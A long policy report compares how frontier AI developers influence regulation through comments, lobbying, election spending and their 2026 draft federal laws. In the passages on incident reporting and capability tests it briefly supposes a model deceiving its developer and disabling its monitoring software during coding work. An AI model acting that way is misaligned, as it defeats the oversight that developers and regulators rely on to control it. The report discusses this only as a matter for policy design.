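OpenAI's proposal is a specific rule with a benchmark cutoff and an outside test. By early 2025, the best models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU, so the example shows how quickly a benchmark can go out of date. But a ranking, unlike a fixed score, adjusts as models improve, so the proposal shows one way to write an exact rule for a fast-changing technology. However, OpenAI could expect to pass this test and gain customers by doing so, which it could not assume about a safety test.

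Anthropic also supported numerical limits in export controls. Under the rules at the time, companies in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic argued that this encouraged smuggling and recommended a lower limit, which a committee of officials would set after weighing smuggling risks against legitimate trade. It also wanted the government to require a formal agreement with any country at high risk of smuggling before that country could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Although chips change quickly, Anthropic still favored a numerical limit, which officials would revise. The same approach could work for a safety threshold. However, limits on chip exports mainly burden chipmakers and foreign buyers, while a safety threshold would restrict Anthropic's own releases.

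Google wanted clear lines of responsibility for harm. It proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be liable for that step, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers. It also wanted the government to mandate open data standards across government cloud services, which would make it easier for agencies to switch suppliers.

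On patents, Google asked for firmer limits on official discretion. The US Patent and Trademark Office had been using its discretion to turn down some patent challenges that met the statutory test. Google thought this was a bad use of discretion and wanted the agency to stop rejecting meritorious requests that way.

On copyright, by contrast, OpenAI preferred a broad principle, fair use, to specific rules. American courts decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair by weighing several factors in each case. OpenAI praised fair use as part of a "balanced and predictable framework" and complained of "rigid copyright rules" elsewhere. Yet at the time it was defending lawsuits over whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use. It was willing to rely on the principle before its application to its own business was settled, perhaps because it expected to win or because the alternatives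 looked worse.

The pace of technology alone makes these requests hard to explain, since companies proposed exact criteria for benchmarks and chips, which change at least as fast as safety practices. A better predictor is whether a precise rule would help or hurt the company making the request. The main exception is Anthropic's proposal for required testing, which would have applied to Anthropic itself.

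Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found sensible ideas on energy and chip exports in companies' submissions to OSTP, but also "long wishlists" of risks for which companies did not want to be liable and laws they did not want to obey. That description fits several submissions, though it fits Anthropic's less well. OSTP had also invited wishlists by asking for priority actions.

### Trade associations and the autumn request

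The September request was even more of an invitation to ask for less regulation. According to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*, hundreds of people and organizations replied. OSTP was interested in "regulatory mismatch", meaning requirements that assume a human does the work, such as mandatory human supervision. Many industry groups asked for preemption, faster permits for data centers, and reliance on existing rules and standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked instead for mandatory independent audits of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in housing and criminal justice.

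Axios describes submissions mostly from associations and think tanks. It mentions none from a frontier developer, though some may have filed. The most surprising request came from NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. NetChoice wanted the administration to discard the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the Biden White House, because they contained "vague and subjective terminology" and covered matters already governed by law. It called the question of what counts as bias "impossibly vague."

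Commitments that were both voluntary and vague should have been the easiest for companies to live with. One reason to object is that vague promises can become burdensome if a later government or court decides to enforce them. Baker and Raskolnikov attribute this fear of uncertain enforcement to large, well-advised corporations. But NetChoice did not ask for clearer commitments. Its submission condemned Europe's "compliance-driven ossification" and warned that a patchwork of 50 state laws would create "impossible compliance burdens" (NetChoice, 2025). Vagueness seems to have been a reason to abolish the commitments, just as specificity can be a reason to oppose a detailed bill.

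Neither OpenAI nor Google had asked the White House in March to drop the commitments. A company that had signed them would have looked bad doing so, but an association can make the request for a whole industry. Members who disagree with an association's position rarely say so publicly, so its comment is poor evidence of what any one member wants. A company's own comment may also leave out requests that an association is making on its behalf.

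Associations can also take more moderate or technical positions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, and the Forum sent its own reply to the February request, *FMF Response* (2025). These four companies were therefore represented at least twice in those comments.

### Studies of thousands of comments

Tran and colleagues studied how commenters of all kinds use evidence. They searched federal notices for terms related to AI and selected 40 dockets, or sets of comments on a single proposal or request, from 10 agencies. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Removing mass mailings, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract every citation and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter,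 adjusting statistically for comment length and for differences between organizations and dockets.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. By the study's estimates, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations. A comment of the same length contains nearly ten if it comes from a university, about nine if from a civil society organization, and between six and seven if from a trade association. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

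OpenAI's March submission, for example, presented three principles about how AI improves with more resources. One was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. OpenAI cited no outside research for any of the three and relied on its own authority.

These results bear on the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain control over regulators by supplying so much technical information that officials come to depend on it and other groups cannot keep up. If companies did this through comments, one would expect their comments to contain more technical evidence than other people's. Tran and colleagues found that business comments contained less, which gives little support to the idea that comments alone are a means of capture. They note that industry has large advantages in other channels, including lobbying, the media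 and testimony to Congress.

Citations are an imperfect measure of the technical information in a comment, however. A developer can describe its unpublished test results or the cost of a proposed requirement without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for this information. The study also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put a technical report. It therefore gives better evidence about how companies support their arguments than about how much officials depend on companies for information.

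Self-citation was common among all kinds of commenters. Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited their own organization's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 included 10 businesses and 13 civil society organizations. Any risk that officials will hear too much of one organization's research therefore comes from a few prolific commenters in several sectors. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64 percent were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues treat that result as exploratory because it rests on 117 citations.

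The study also found that trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations. This is plausible, but the study did not match individual companies with the associations that represent them.

Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each comment endorsed, which is the study's main limitation on the question of principles and rules. A well-sourced comment could support either a broad duty or an exact one. Frontier developers also wrote only a small fraction of the 709 business comments. The study therefore can't show what developers want. It also can't show whether they got it, because many of the dockets had not led to any regulation.

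Carvão and colleagues tried to classify the opinions in the March submissions. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society. The model gave each submission up to two labels from a list of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" for those who stress speed and deregulation, or "Safety Advocate" for those who stress catastrophic risk.

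One analysis of the public comments concluded that industry generally favored light regulation but was far from unanimous. It described OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist, and Microsoft and IBM as closer to advocates of responsible AI, who emphasize trust and documentation but want to keep most measures voluntary. Anthropic stood out by arguing for safety requirements. Venture capital firms were more hostile to regulation than most large companies. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, wanted the government to punish people who use AI to do harm and to leave model developers free of "onerous regulatory hoops".

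The close reading is more useful here than the automated labels. "Civil society" included private individuals, local governments, banks and trade associations, so the numbers can't be used to compare industry cleanly with the public. The model was also instructed to treat an emphasis on American leadership as a sign of a "National Security Hawk". Since OSTP had asked how to preserve American dominance, a company could get that label just by answering the question. None of the six labels distinguishes commenters who prefer broad duties from those who prefer exact ones.

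An earlier study found the same gap in Europe. In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), the political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analyzed responses to public consultations held before the AI Act. Every type of respondent supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI and wanted laxer rules than other groups did. The difference was greater in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as one would expect if economic interests shape what companies write.

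### How the question shapes the answer

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of President Biden's Commerce Department, requested comments on how audits, assessments and certifications could make AI systems accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments.

OpenAI's 2023 comment supported registration and licensing requirements for future versions of the most capable models. Licensing is among the most binding forms of regulation, since a company without a license may not operate. Less than two years later, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a purely voluntary partnership. Anthropic also asked for more regulation in 2023 than it did later, including advance registration of large training runs, a fairly specific duty. Google's position changed less. In 2023 the company opposed a single AI regulator and wanted NIST to advise existing industry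 regulators, and in 2025 it still favored existing agencies and technical standards.

OpenAI may have changed its mind as competition grew, or it may have judged that an administration devoted to deregulation would ignore a request for licensing. It may also have supported licensing in 2023 partly because a license would have been harder for its rivals to obtain. The comments cannot settle this, because they show only what a company was willing to ask of a particular government in public, in answer to a particular question. Google's preference for technical standards is better evidence of a lasting view because Google kept it after the administration changed. Anthropic's support for required testing also deserves some weight, because the company would have had to comply and was writing to officials who had not asked for new duties.

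A company's silence on a topic in its comment is weaker evidence of its position than what it wrote. OSTP did not ask in 2025 how specific a safety duty should be, which may explain why few companies discussed it. Several companies had to be more explicit in 2026, when they wrote their own legislative proposals.

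## Lobbying disclosures and political spending

Developers also lobby government in private, and American law requires them to disclose some of this lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must report quarterly on its efforts to influence Congress and the federal executive branch.

### What a company must disclose

On the form, filers report the client, the amount spent to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills involved, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven lobbyists and contacts with both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It also lists twelve numbered bills, up from three in the previous quarter's report (Anthropic, 2026).

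| Subject | Bills |
|---|---|
| Chips and export controls | MATCH Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act |
| Defense and intelligence | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Intelligence Authorization Act |
| Jobs and the economy | Workforce Transparency Act, Economy of the Future Commission Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Children and consumers | GUARD Act, KIDS Act |
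| Infrastructure | Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act |

Anthropic also listed the annual defense bill, the federal budget and an AI National Security Safeguards Act that had no bill number. For most of these it described its interest only as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader can't tell whether it supported a bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. The form doesn't require a company to state its position, name the officials its lobbyists met or break down its spending by issue.

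The disclosure entry "Matters related to Export Controls and Distillation" is broad enough to cover both a request for stricter controls on chips and a request for relief from the controls on Anthropic's own models. In 2025 Anthropic publicly asked for tighter limits on chip exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), set off a scramble to negotiate.

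OpenAI disclosed much less. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists topics such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright" but no bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from an earlier lobbying engagement, including one on how federal agencies should manage AI risk. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires bill numbers only "to the maximum extent practicable". That wording is itself a principle, and two companies in the same business have followed it in very different detail. OpenAI may not have lobbied on any particular bill that quarter, but outsiders can't easily check.

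The European Union's Transparency Register, like the American disclosure system, does not require a company to disclose its position on legislation or the wording it proposed. Companies that lobby EU institutions list the legislative files they try to influence, and the European Commission separately publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Companies update their entries once a year and give their costs as a range, so the figures are less exact than American ones. The main sanction for staying off the register is losing access, since senior officials are not supposed to meet unregistered lobbyists.

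### A lobbying paper that became public

The text of lobbying documents sometimes becomes public. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper about the draft AI Act. TIME magazine obtained it from the Commission through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Journalists would have had more trouble obtaining a similar paper from Congress, because the U.S. Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not legislators.

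European lawmakers were then considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category that carries detailed duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also opposed an amendment that would have added systems to the category if people could mistake their output for human work. OpenAI thought the act's other requirements, to label AI-generated content and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, would be enough. The European Parliament left the amendment out of the text it approved in June 2023, though OpenAI's paper may not have been the reason.

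The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, compiled companies' lobbying positions in 2025. It reported that Google similarly wanted regulation to apply further down the value chain, to those who put general-purpose models to particular uses.

OpenAI's paper is much better evidence than a spending total, but it doesn't show that the company preferred vague law. OpenAI wanted the high-risk duties to apply to fewer systems, and it was willing to accept a labeling duty, which is fairly specific, in place of the amendment. It objected to the burden and to who would carry it. A developer with that objection could oppose a broad duty or an exact one, depending on which covered its models.

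### How much the companies spend

Axios reported most of the quarterly figures below, in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and its July 2026 article on Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 figures are from Legilist, a database of lobbying filings. The half-year totals, except Meta's, are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta's total adds Axios' second-quarter figure to the $7.1 million reported for the first quarter by Tech Oversight, a group critical of the industry.

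| Federal lobbying, $ million | July–Sept. 2025 | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | April–June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | about 6.5 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend the least of the five, but their spending is growing fastest. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled from the first half of 2025, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

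Figures for the third quarter of 2026 are less complete. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may also be counting fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its total should not be compared with the figures in the table.

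Reported lobbying totals can vary by source. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts Alphabet's second-quarter spending at $5.3 million, while Axios puts Google's at $3.6 million. The difference may come from other parts of Alphabet that file their own reports.

No one can separate what Meta, Google and Microsoft spend on AI lobbying from what they spend on other lobbying. In the second quarter, Meta lobbied on AI transparency, online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure, and reported one sum for all of it. Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety in late 2025, and also has interests in taxes, trade and content moderation. Nearly all of Anthropic's lobbying concerns AI, but much of it is about health care, energy or military purchasing. An increase in a company's total spending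 therefore doesn't show that it lobbied more on safety duties.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) searched the text of lobbying filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" and found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI issues in 2025. This method counts a lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Both figures show that Washington is paying more attention to AI, but they don't separate lobbying for specific rules, such as a reporting deadline, from lobbying for broad principles, such as a duty of reasonable care.

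### Influence outside the federal totals

The federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where legislators have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a plan he calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade large states to pass matching safety laws, which together would work as a national standard. He said the company had done especially well by working through governors, who worry about losing the economic benefits of AI.

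Politico reported that the California and New York laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences and that its lobbyists had substantial input. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom denied that anyone had outsized influence, and Lehane has a reason to exaggerate his success. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the safety group Encode AI and a frequent opponent of OpenAI, agrees that the company had an effect. He said it had worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53 and had pressed Governor Hochul to bring New York's law closer to California's. He was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI later endorsed the Illinois bill, which mandates audits.

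The state laws OpenAI favored contain binding and sometimes exact duties, so the company was not simply holding out for broad principles. Its preference fits better with a wish to control the content of the law, since companies write their own frameworks. At least until the Illinois endorsement, it also fits better with a wish for weak enforcement.

Paying lobbyists is only one way to influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts regulation away from the public's interests and toward its own. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The interviewees mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of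 others.

Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten pointed to companies' influence over academic research, and nine to their control of the information that reaches policymakers. Seven thought that officials defer to companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

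Most of these channels would barely show up in a lobbying report. For example, a company that persuades officials that the central issue is competition with China may never need to ask them to weaken a clause.

The number of experts in the study who mentioned a channel does not measure how well it works. The 17 experts follow the same debates and may have formed their views from the same few episodes. The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI greatly increased their spending. The interviews are more useful for suggesting where to look for influence than for proving that a company changed a particular law.

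### Election groups on opposing sides

In 2026 the largest sums went into elections. Much of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future is the best-known group favoring lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million during the year to elect sympathetic members of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the group. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that he and his wife also gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by the spring, according to Politico.

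Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Together, the two gifts are more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that promotes AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives to both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*).

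The two sides spent against each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, which Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future spent well over $1 million against him. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him, by Earle's account.

Anthropic's donations contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But they don't show that Anthropic's motives are selfless. James Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat whom Earle quotes, thinks that companies benefit from regulation because it hinders their competitors. A company that fears catastrophe and a company that wants to burden its rivals might support the same candidate, so a donation isn't enough to identify the motive behind it.

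An executive's political donation is also poor evidence of a company's position. Brockman funded candidates who favor lighter regulation in the same year that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international body to certify AI companies, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported.

The wish to avoid fines under existing state law does not easily explain these sums. Leading the Future spent more against Bores, a House candidate, than the maximum penalty for a first violation of the law he had sponsored. Its funders must have expected more to be at stake, such as heavier duties in a future federal law or the example his election would set for other politicians.

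The race is even weaker evidence of how specific the funders wanted the law to be. Governor Hochul had faulted Bores's original bill for lacking specificity, so a group that spent money to defeat him could have objected to a vague law, a binding one, or both. The groups' stated aims add little, because they describe how much regulation each side wants but not what form it should take. When Anthropic announced its first donation to the side that favors safety rules, it said the country needed "flexible regulation".

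## The companies' own proposals for legislation in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for a federal law on frontier AI. The plans are better evidence than lobbying reports or donations of how specific a company wants its duties to be, because they contain provisions that a legislature could adopt or reject. They also let readers check the common suspicion that developers offer exact rules about who must file which documents but leave open how safe a model has to be.

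A year earlier, Anthropic had openly argued against exact safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quotes its warning that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed minimum transparency standards instead, on the grounds that safety practices were still at an early stage. Developers would publish a safety framework, and the law would forbid them to lie about following it.

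By June 2026, Anthropic had decided that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and asked for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

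OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework (2026) on June 10, and Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) on June 25. In November, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies' positions with those of Meta and Microsoft in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. They found a variety of proposals "without clear rules". They used an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for Meta's position and a 2023 policy blueprint for Microsoft's.

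In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, and FARO is the industry-funded regulator that Google wants to create. A dash means that Pielemeier and colleagues report no position.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figures | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until a capability test replaces the number | — | Developers of highly capable models, and data centers that train them |
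| Process duties and deadlines | Safety framework, yearly certification, risk report every six months, incident report within 15 days, regular outside evaluation starting within six months | Safety framework, transparency reports, yearly audit, incident reports with no deadline | Safety framework, yearly procedural audit, a signed statement before each materially new model | Government access to partly trained models | Yearly transparency report, advance notice of large training runs |
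| Safety threshold | No "significant risk of catastrophic harm" after safeguards | Remaining risks "appropriately managed" | The developer's own thresholds, later FARO's standards | — | — |
| Who judges it | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI gives an opinion, and the developer decides | The developer, later independent auditors | — | A new regulator |
| Who can stop a release | An agency or a court, on listed grounds | The developer | The developer, with FARO's later powers unclear | The developer | The regulator, by refusing a license |
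| Penalties | Fines that grow with global revenue and repeated violations | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | None stated | — | — |
| Preemption | Narrow, and only under a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Yes, for the same frontier risks, once a federal framework is in place | Federal government in the lead, with no explicit request | Requested in 2025 | — |

### Coverage and paperwork

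Anthropic's plan defines most precisely which companies the law would cover. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the usual American figure, but a company must also meet one of the two financial tests, so a startup that trains a large model would be exempt. The revenue threshold is five times the roughly $100 million Anthropic suggested in 2025. That increase doesn't fit the idea that the company wants to burden small rivals, although Axios expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

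The risk report, due every six months, is also fairly specific. A developer would describe what its models can do in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. It would then explain which threats it tracks, which safeguards it has added, and how much risk remains. The report would also cover models used only by the company's own staff if they are substantially riskier than those on sale. Anthropic adds a demanding principle that the public version should let a reader reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. An evaluator could check this by reading both versions.

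The 15-day deadline for incident reports is a rule, but what triggers it is less definite. One type of reportable incident, which concerns alignment directly, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If a model disabled its monitoring software during routine coding work, the deadline would apply only if the developer decided that the incident showed this increase in risk.

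OpenAI wants most of the same documents but leaves nearly all the details to lawmakers. Its blueprint has no compute threshold, revenue test or reporting deadline. OpenAI says it is offering "guiding principles for institutional design rather than prescribing every implementation detail", the plainest statement of a preference for principles in any of the 2026 plans. It does want Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, which contain exact deadlines, but those deadlines differ and OpenAI doesn't choose among them.

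Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, and warns that such gaps can take years to fill. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents operators must report. Khan expects a similar fight over "critical safety incident" and "dangerous model behavior", which OpenAI uses without defining.

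Google's plan is less specific than Anthropic's but more specific than OpenAI's. Google considers the amount of computation used in training a poor guide to risk. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the law professor Kevin Frazier in an interview that smaller models are becoming more capable, so a law based on size will miss some of the dangerous ones (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Google would still use 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a placeholder threshold until FARO or NIST writes a test of capabilities.

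The suspicion about exact paperwork is therefore correct for Anthropic, partly correct for Google and mostly wrong for OpenAI.

### How safe is safe enough

None of the companies proposes a numerical limit on risk. Anthropic's proposal comes closest to a safety threshold. It lists four violations that would allow an agency to act. Three are procedural: the developer failed to complete its reports or evaluations, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is that the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards in place.

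"Significant" is a principle, and people who agree on the facts could still reasonably disagree about what it covers. Suppose terrorists have a 1 percent chance each year of carrying out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and a new model raises the chance to 1.5 percent. The model adds five expected deaths a year. The developer could call the increase insignificant because an attack is still very unlikely. An evaluator could answer that the model has made a catastrophe 50 percent more likely. Anthropic's wording supports either view, and a real evaluator would not have such precise probabilities.

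Who applies the wording therefore matters even more. Anthropic offers lawmakers several possible limits on the agency's power. Under one, which it calls "cabined discretion", the agency may not seek a remedy "based on its own assessment of risk". If the agency's experts thought a model was dangerous but the developer and the evaluator did not, the agency could object only to how the evaluation was done. A developer is unlikely to report that its own model poses a significant risk and then release it, so the evaluator's judgment would usually be decisive.

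By default, the developer would choose that evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign one of the best at random. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's job, which would make the limit on official judgment much less important.

Still, the audit in Anthropic's proposal would be substantive. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, and publish its view of whether the developer had assessed the level of risk correctly. The developer could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. A company that wanted to control the content of its safety duties, or to make violations harder to prove, would have no reason to propose such an audit.

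OpenAI also proposes requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough experts and equipment. CAISI would assess what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. The yearly audit would be narrower. Khan points out that it would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. She also notes that OpenAI's provisions on evaluation and whistleblowers rely on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

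Google's proposed FARO would be a private body, funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency, with a board of independent directors and company representatives. Google modeled it on organizations including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. At first, each developer would follow its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year only whether it had done so. After FARO had adopted benchmarks and technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits, but Google gives no date for this.

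Google would also protect companies from embarrassment during an audit by having auditors read a predefined set of documents, letting companies correct problems before the report became final, and sending the report to FARO in confidence. These protections would avoid giving attackers a published list of security weaknesses, but they would also prevent outsiders from learning that a developer had broken its own promises. It is unclear whether the early audits would be compulsory. Under Google's paper, developers would attest to FARO before a release that they had followed their frameworks, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), which introduced the paper, called the audits "voluntary".

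The capability test that Google would eventually use is also narrower, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google does not mention loss of control as part of the test, although Anthropic and OpenAI both include it among the risks a law should cover. A model that deceived its developer but had no special skill with weapons or hacking might never count as a frontier model under this test. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* makes a related criticism of the whole paper, that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem" as well as recommending rules.

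### Who could stop a release

The plans differ most over what happens when a company and outside experts disagree. For example, experts examining a model just before its release might conclude that it would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, while the developer disagrees.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the experts work for CAISI and can recommend further safeguards. The developer must publish the experts' findings and explain its response, but may then release the model. OpenAI states that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier and colleagues write that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but they relied on the shorter agenda that OpenAI (2026) published a day after the blueprint. That agenda supports required evaluations but omits the sentence denying CAISI a veto.

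OpenAI's plan would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, whatever the reason. If CAISI could finish two evaluations a month and five developers submitted models in the same month, three could go on sale without an official finding. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate, hiring about 100 engineers would use the whole budget and leave nothing for secure computers. Khan concludes that OpenAI's plan moves the requirement from "mandatory" closer to "advisory", and that it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of automatically allowing the release.

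There are reasons to deny an evaluator a veto. Khan accepts that withholding one avoids "a single government censor" between a company and the public. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked the choice of CAISI because a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests was less likely to turn testing into a licensing system. Mowshowitz doubts that a formal veto would matter much in an extreme case. If CAISI found something alarming enough, he expects that the government would intervene with or without specific authority and that the major developers would cooperate. This is much less reassuring when a finding is worrying but disputed. Khan argues that, for catastrophic risks in particular, publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release, and suing the company later doesn't undo the harm.

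Under Anthropic's plan, the experts' conclusion would have legal consequences if the experts were the independent evaluators. An agency could seek a fine, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Khan describes this as a testing regime in which the government can "block or reverse deployments that fail". The plan's text is more tentative. It presents the power as one of several "possible approaches", and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". Evaluations would be regular but not tied to each release, and a developer would have to publish a system card, its public account of a model's risks, only when it released the model. The agency would therefore often act after the public had access. In one version it would also have to sue first, though a court could allow temporary measures against an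 imminent catastrophe.

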